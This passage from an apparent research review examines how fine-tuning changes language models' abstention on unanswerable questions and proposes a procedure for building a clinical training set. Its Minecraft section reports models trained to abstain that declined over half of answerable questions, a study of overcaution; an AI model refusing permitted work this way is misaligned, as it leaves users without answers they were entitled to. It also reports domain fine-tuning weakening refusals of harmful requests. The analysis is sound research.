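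The specialist model used more assertive wording but had lower internal confidence than its starting model in only three of the seven pairs. The three larger scientific models all had higher internal confidence than their starting models.

Supported claims fell by five to seven points in the four pairs whose developers continued pretraining on papers or textbooks, and by at most about two points in the other three. The further pretraining may have caused the larger drops, rather than the fine-tuning on questions and answers, but all four models are based on Qwen, so the starting model could also be the cause. Mixing in general instructions doesn't clearly prevent a drop. SciTulu's developers did so and its score held up, but SciLitLLM's developers also used a large general instruction set and its score fell. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such factors.

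Even a clear drop in these scores would be evidence that fine-tuning had damaged the model's recall or made it worse at choosing what to write, not that the model had stopped abstaining.

### Medicine

The medical evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* reports results for Google's MedGemma 4B and for Gemma 3 4B, the general chat model of the same size and family. The researchers took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, deleted a key fact from each and added "abstain" to the options. They scored the models on about 700 questions from each set and used the rest to calibrate a separate measure of uncertainty.

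They ran each set with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without solved examples, giving eight comparisons on the altered questions. MedGemma abstained less than Gemma in all eight, with rates of 0.3% to 1.4% compared with Gemma's 1.4% to 4.4%. On the original MedQA questions, with reasoning and no examples, MedGemma was right 53% of the time and Gemma 39%.

The direction of the differences is consistent with the concern that training without unanswerable questions teaches models always to answer, but the differences are tiny. In one typical MedQA setting, it was 7 abstentions against 17, out of 705 questions. The eight comparisons reuse the same questions, so they are not independent. Most importantly, Gemma had hardly any useful abstention to lose. It abstained on an average of 2.4% of the altered MedQA questions and 2.1% of the intact ones, so removing facts barely changed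 how often it abstained.

The prompt's instruction to make a "best effort" and select the correct answer may have suppressed abstention in both models. Also, not every altered question calls for abstention. Human reviewers thought it appropriate for 38 of the 49 they examined.

General models differ from one another far more than the two models in this pair do. In one setting, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 71% of the altered MedQA questions, but also on 60% of the intact ones. Fine-tuning Qwen into a medical model could therefore remove a great deal of abstention, most of it unwarranted.

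The paper's finding that Qwen models abstain slightly less with "thinking" mode on is unreliable. On AMBOSS, the "thinking" abstention rates of the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters equal, within rounding, the average of two other published results, one with solved examples and one without. This looks like a data-processing mistake.

Stronger general models also do badly on incomplete medical questions. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all information about the patient from the medical questions in MediQ, and abstention recall was close to zero. A medical developer may therefore have little abstention to preserve on exam-style questions and would have to teach it from the start.

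### Customer support and safety refusals

Ordinary business data can also weaken safety refusal. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages, then tested the models on harmful requests. The share of strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the training messages still contained customers' personal details.

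The experiment doesn't show that the booking assistants stopped abstaining from questions they can't answer, only that they refused fewer harmful requests. A harmful request usually has an answer, often one the model can give correctly, so complying doesn't require making up an answer. Du and Hu's measurements also suggest that refusal and abstention have largely separate bases inside a model. A test of abstention would have to ask the assistants something like the check-out time of a hotel that doesn't exist.

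## How many unanswerable items to include and how to make them

*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking assistant used by more than 40 financial institutions. Its developers built it from Gemma 3 12B, a general chat model from Google, and tried a range of shares of unanswerable questions in the training data before choosing one. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a bank's documents for passages related to the customer's question, and the model answers from those passages and cites them. If a customer asks about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early and no passage gives it, the model should say that it doesn't know.

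The developers took questions from real banking conversations, paired each one with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and always used "I don't know" as the target response. They tried making these items 10% to 30% of the training data, in steps of two percentage points, and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have answered. They don't report results for each percentage, and their tests didn't include 0%, so they don't show how the model would have behaved without these items.

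They tested the finished model on 258 banking questions. The F1 score here combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions that it answers:

| Model | Abstained | F1 on answers | Answer quality (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, the starting model | 4.3% | 0.964 | 5.70 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 0.936 | 6.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 0.900 | 5.72 |

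### How many of the banking questions had no answer

Katerenchuk and colleagues call Gemma's abstention rate unsafe, GPT-4.1's excessive and their own calibrated. Whether 12.0% is a good rate depends on how many of the 258 questions were unanswerable, and they say only that some were. Another of their experiments gives a minimum. They trained versions of the model on different parts of the data and reported what percentage of each version's abstentions were correct. In whole questions, the percentages come to:

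| Training data | Abstentions | Correct | On answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External data only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal data only | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| Both, mixed together | 120 | 47 | 73 |
| External first, then internal | 34 | 19 | 15 |

The version trained on the mixture abstained correctly on 47 questions, so at least 47 of the 258, or 18%, had no answer. FinRAG-12B abstained only 31 times, so it answered at least 16 questions that it should have declined to answer, and probably more. The two-stage version in this experiment, which is the closest to the finished model, abstained on at most 40% of the unanswerable questions (19 of at least 47). GPT-4.1's 52 abstentions aren't obviously excessive, although its lower F1 score suggests that some were mistakes.

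The F1 score apparently excludes answers to unanswerable questions. The version trained only on external data answered all of them, and if those 47 or more answers had counted as errors, its F1 score could not have exceeded about 0.90. It was 0.972, the highest of any version. So the fall from 0.964 to 0.936 measures how much the abstention training lowered performance on answerable questions, and no published score measures how much it improved performance on unanswerable ones.

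The 22% figure is also ambiguous, and a developer who copied it could reasonably build three quite different training sets. The 17,795 unanswerable items are 18% of the full set of 98,648, and 22% only as a proportion of the other 80,853 items. Training also ran in two stages, with all the unanswerable items in the second, where they made up 46%.

The order of training mattered at least as much as the share of unanswerable items. The model abstained on 46.5% of the test questions when the developers mixed all the data together, but on only 13.2% when they trained on the external data first. The mixed run may have gone wrong, since its answer quality fell to 3.28 out of 10, and the two stages used different learning rates. Even so, a share that works in one training schedule may not work in another.

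The version trained only on external data comes close to the missing 0% version. It abstained once in 258 questions, while the untrained Gemma abstained 11 times. The passages in the external data contain the answers by design, so training didn't require the model to state facts it had no access to. Unfamiliar facts are therefore an unlikely cause of the drop in abstentions, which is some evidence that answered questions alone can suppress abstention. The evidence is weak because the difference is only ten questions and nobody has reported how many of Gemma's 11 abstentions were correct.

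Results from real customers are inconclusive. At one large US credit union, the assistant resolved 84.5% of queries with FinRAG-12B, up from 77.4% with an older model built on Mistral 7B. The improvement may come from FinRAG-12B's better starting model, and the resolution rate doesn't measure whether the model was right to abstain.

### Random passages and related ones

The easiest way to make an unanswerable item is to pair a question with a passage it wasn't written for. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuned Q&A* (2022), a guide the company has since archived, recommended this for a model that answers questions about the 2020 Olympics, with "No sufficient context for answering the question" as the target answer.

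Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how badly random pairing can fail. They fine-tuned T5-XL, an older Google model, on answerable items from Natural Questions and on questions paired with random passages. They then had ChatGPT write harder test passages. For the question of who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praises the actor's performance without giving a name. Another describes Jack Gleeson, who did play the part, walking through Dublin, but doesn't mention the role. The model's abstention rates were:

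| Unanswerable items in training | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 items | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained on random passages had evidently learned to check whether the passage and the question shared a topic. That check is nearly useless in a real product, because a search system almost always returns passages on the right topic. A developer who tested the model only on random passages would have missed this problem, because the model scored 98% on them.

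SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are harder because each one is related to its passage. Adding them appears to solve the problem completely, but the test includes no answerable questions with passages written by ChatGPT. A model that had become too cautious, or that abstained whenever a passage read like ChatGPT's prose, would also score close to 100%. The evidence that random passages don't work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that SQuAD 2.0 questions do.

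### What too much abstention costs

A developer can also include too many unanswerable items. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. A search system supplied five passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 were about details documented later, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. For that question, the search finds pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, and a good reply says that the information on copper is missing.

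Two of the models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, had gone through preference optimization that taught them to answer from retrieved documents and abstain otherwise. The table compares them with the models they were built from. The starting models' attempt rates are estimates from their published accuracy figures:

| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
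| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Both models abstained correctly about nine times out of ten, but they also declined more than half of the questions that had answers. Their starting models answered many of those declined questions correctly, with an accuracy of 43.2% on the ones Trust-Align 3B declined and 52.4% on the ones the 7B model declined.

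Thakur and colleagues point out that the test, unlike the setting the models were trained for, also accepts answers from a model's own memory. That difference can explain only a small part of the loss. The search supplied the passage with the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, and a model that answered only from the documents could still have attempted those.

They also say that the Trust-Align models were about as accurate as their starting models on the questions each attempted, at 52.2% against 50.3% for the smaller pair. But the two models attempted different sets of questions. On the questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted, its starting model's accuracy works out at about 57%. The same calculation for the larger pair gives 65% for the starting model, compared with 57.4% for Trust-Align 7B. So the training seems to have made the models answer somewhat less accurately, as well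 as less often.

Suppose 5% of the questions a product receives have no answer and the 3B models behave as they did on *Minecraft*. Out of 1,000 questions, the model trained with Trust-Align would correctly abstain on about 27 more than its starting model, and would give about 250 fewer correct answers and roughly 260 fewer wrong ones. That is a poor tradeoff for a hobbyist's game assistant, but it might be a good one for a model that answers questions about drug doses.

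Abstention training doesn't have to reduce attempts at answerable questions this much. Abstain-R1, the 3B model that Liang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Most of the change came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5 3B reached 75.7% and 75.9%, so the training added 12 points of correct abstention and lowered attempts by about three points. Gemma 4 31B, a general model, did better overall, with 83.3% correct abstention and 95.7% attempts, though it had also helped to check the benchmark's questions, which may have favoured it. Choosing a better starting model can evidently matter more than fine-tuning a weak one to abstain.

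These results don't show at what share of unanswerable items the harm begins, because the benchmark tests finished models and doesn't vary their training data. Liang and colleagues provide a limited comparison of amounts by adding worked examples to their supervised training for the problems they otherwise used in reinforcement learning. Abstention recall rose from 51.9% to 78.4%, but over-abstention also rose from 17.3% to 24.1%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 55.4% to 47.1%.

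### Advice from OpenAI and Google

Official fine-tuning guides contain little about the balance between answers and abstentions. The clearest warning, in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, is that a model will probably refuse too often if 60% of the replies in its training data say "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of replies should say so in use. By the prior-shift formula, a model that had fully learned the 60% share would overestimate the odds that a question is unanswerable by a factor of 28.5. It would treat a 10% chance that a question is unanswerable as a 76% chance.

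The same page advises developers to make sure that each training example contains all the information needed for the reply. Its example is a model that learns to compliment users on traits they never mentioned, because the replies in its training conversations did so. The example of the vet who had already weighed the dog has the same problem. Developers could fix such examples by adding the missing information to the question, without adding any abstentions.

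Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends that training examples match the traffic expected in production. Its example is about format, such as whether a prompt contains a labelled context. Applying the same principle to the share of unanswerable questions seems reasonable, but it goes beyond Google's advice.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* tells developers to hold back part of the training data and compare the fine-tuned model with the original on it. This is sound advice, but if every question in the corpus has an answer, the held-back part will contain no unanswerable questions, and the comparison can't show whether the fine-tuned model has become less likely to abstain when it should.

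OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that a task should be "guess-proof", because rewards for lucky guesses make the training signal noisy. It also says that training can't improve a model that never succeeds at the task. This is probably why the small mathematics specialist hardly learned to abstain when 10% of its problems were unanswerable.

Neither company recommends a particular share. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer accepts new users.

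### A procedure for a clinical training set

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions from clinicians, each with an extract from a treatment guideline and an answer based on it. The plan is to fine-tune a general chat model that will answer such questions from extracts found by a search system. The steps below would add abstention to this answer-always corpus. Some have experiments behind them and some rest on judgement:

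| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Measure the starting model's abstention | Experiment: rates differ greatly between models |
| Estimate the unanswerable share in real use | Statistical theory, with no direct test on chatbots |
| Turn real items into near misses | Experiment, mainly with an older model |
| Cover each kind of abstention | Experiment: transfer between kinds is uneven |
| Vary the wording | Mostly judgement |
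| Train at several shares, including 0% | Experiment: the best share differs between models |
| Choose by the costs of the errors | Judgement about the costs |
| Retest on kinds absent from training | Experiment: good results on one kind can hide failure on another |

**Measuring the starting model.** The developer first sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 items, 500 for choosing between versions of the model and 500 for a final test, and pairs each item with an unanswerable question. Both tests then contain 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. With 500 unanswerable questions, a measured abstention recall of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. For a kind of unanswerable question with only 100 items, the margin is about nine points, so small differences between kinds mean little.

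The starting model is tested with the product's prompt, and then again with a few solved examples added. Liang and colleagues found that five examples, one of them unanswerable, raised Qwen2.5 3B's abstention recall from 9.4% to 59.2%, while over-abstention rose from 18.8% to 23.2%. Some of that gain probably came from format. Still, if a better prompt makes the starting model abstain well, the aim is to keep that behaviour during fine-tuning, and rehearsal or SEAT's penalty may be enough.

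**Estimating the share in use.** Next, two clinicians independently label 400 real queries, each with the extracts that the search system returned. If they agree that 60 are unanswerable, the estimated share is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The share of questions that are unanswerable depends heavily on the definition. According to Abdumalikov and colleagues, the team that built Natural Questions found no relevant text for 50.5% of its initial search queries and no straightforward answer for another 14.7%. The unanswerable share of those searches could therefore be anything from about a seventh to two thirds. For the clinical product, a question should count as unanswerable if the extracts supplied with it don't support an answer, even if the answer is elsewhere in the guideline. A better search system would then lower the share.

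**Calculating the number of items.** With N answered items, a developer who wants unanswerable ones to make up a share s of the whole set must add

U = sN / (1 − s).

Adding 1,000 unanswerable items to the remaining 9,000 therefore gives a 10% share, adding 2,250 gives 20%, and adding 3,857 gives 30%. Adding 1,800, which is 20% of 9,000, would give only 16.7% because the added items also increase the total. FinRAG-12B's 22% and 18% differ for the same reason, as the first is relative to the answerable items and the second to the total.

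**Making near misses.** A near miss is a real item with one change that makes it unanswerable. For example, an item might say that a child weighs 20 kg and needs paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram, and ask for the dose. The answer is 300 mg. If the developer removes the weight, the question has no answer, and the target response becomes a request for the weight. Both versions go into the training set, so the model can't tell from the topic which one to answer.

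It is also worth making some changes that don't affect the answer. If the same item gives the child's age, the developer can delete that instead and keep the answer of 300 mg. Without such controls, the model might learn to abstain whenever a detail is missing. No experiment seems to have tested them, but they take little work to make.

If the 60 unanswerable queries in the sample divide into 24, 18, 12 and 6 of the following kinds, a 20% share would contain:

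| Kind | Change to a real item | Target reply | Items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing patient detail | Delete the child's weight | Ask for the weight | 900 |
| Not in the extracts | Supply the adult section for a question about children | Say that the extracts don't cover children | 675 |
| No settled diagnosis | Delete the biopsy result | Name the diagnoses that remain possible and ask for the result | 450 |
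| False premise | Ask what dose of amoxicillin clears influenza | Explain that antibiotics don't act on the influenza virus | 225 |

Matching the proportions to real use is a judgement. Including every kind of unanswerable item is better supported, because the small version of Tülu 3 got worse on missing context while improving on most other kinds. Unfamiliar facts need less attention in this product because the extracts supply them. If an answered item's extract doesn't contain its answer, the developer can replace the extract or relabel the item as unanswerable.

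Items made by deleting a fact need checking, because the deletion doesn't always make the question unanswerable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 13% of o3-mini's changes to mathematics problems were faulty. At that rate, nearly 300 of the 2,250 clinical items would have the wrong target. Clinicians can check a random 200 to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, then decide whether to check the rest.

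Language models can do some of this work, preferably with one model writing the items and a different one checking them. The choice of checker matters. In trials for the *Minecraft* benchmark, one model rejected none of 144 draft questions that were supposed to be answerable, while another rejected 11 of 213. Thakur and colleagues chose the stricter model and still found 21 malformed questions when they read all the unanswerable ones. They also allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page. The same limits would stop a few long guidelines from dominating the clinical set.

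**Varying the wording.** A model can learn to spot unanswerable items by their style. To test for this, Thakur and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's words alone whether it was answerable. After they removed the names of things in the game, it scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The developer can run the same test on the clinical items and rewrite them if the score is much higher. Words such as "new" and "recently" can reveal whether a question is answerable, so the benchmark's builders discarded questions that contained them. In a pilot, listing the forbidden words in the writing model's instructions made the questions stiffer and raised the classifier's score from 0.64 to 0.73.

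The target replies to unanswerable items should vary as well. FinRAG-12B's fixed "I don't know" is easy to count, but a reply that names the missing information is more useful, for example to a doctor who forgot to give a patient's weight. If the starting model already abstains well, the developer can use its own replies as targets.

False-premise items may teach a model to deny that real things exist. Some models in the *Minecraft* test replied that copper horse armor didn't exist. It was real but newer than their documents. Such denials made up 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions. A clinical model that has learned to reject false premises might likewise tell a doctor that a recently approved drug isn't real. The developer can guard against this by including questions about real drugs that the extracts omit, with target answers stating only that the extracts don't mention them.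 Nobody has measured how well this precaution works.

The developer then trains versions with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% unanswerable items, keeping the 9,000 answered items, the prompt and the order of training the same. The 0% version requires one extra run, and it is the only one that shows how the original corpus affects abstention. Training each version twice, with the items in a different random order each time, would show how much of the difference between versions is noise.

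**Choosing by cost.** Let π′ be the unanswerable share in use, r the abstention recall, and w and a the shares of answerable questions on which the model is wrong or abstains. If a wrong answer costs c_w and an unnecessary abstention costs c_a, the average cost per question is

c_w [π′(1 − r) + (1 − π′)w] + c_a (1 − π′)a.

The next table applies this to made-up results for 1,000 questions, 150 of them unanswerable. An unnecessary abstention costs 1 point, and a wrong answer costs 5 or 10:

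| Share in training | Correct | Wrong, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Answered, unanswerable | Cost at 5 | Cost at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 680 | 153 | 17 | 135 | 1,457 | 2,897 |
| 10% | 663 | 136 | 51 | 60 | 1,031 | 2,011 |
| 20% | 646 | 119 | 85 | 30 | 830 | 1,575 |
| 30% | 510 | 102 | 238 | 21 | 853 | 1,468 |

The 0% version would get the highest ordinary exam score because it gives the most correct answers. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer, the 20% version is best. With a penalty of 10, the 30% version is best, even though it declines more than a quarter of the questions it should answer. Moving from 20% to 30% avoids 26 wrong answers but adds 153 unnecessary abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 5.9 times as bad as an unnecessary abstention. The hospital's clinicians are better placed than the developer to set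 that ratio. They may also want to set separate penalties for different errors, since a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong date for a follow-up visit.

Real users will ask unanswerable questions that fit none of the four kinds. To see how the model might handle them, the developer can train another version at the chosen share of unanswerable items, but without the 225 false-premise items, and test it on false-premise questions. If recall on those questions falls sharply, abstention hasn't spread much beyond the kinds in the training set, and the version trained on all four kinds is likely to fail on other unfamiliar ones. The test should also include answerable questions from outside medicine and some requests for creative writing, because Becker and colleagues' model learned to decline requests for poems and jokes.

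The developer then runs the final test, which wasn't used to choose the version, on the chosen version. The developer should repeat that test whenever the search system changes, even if the model stays the same. When Thakur and colleagues let models ask for up to two further searches, correct abstentions fell from an average of 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. In one case, after one search, a model correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.
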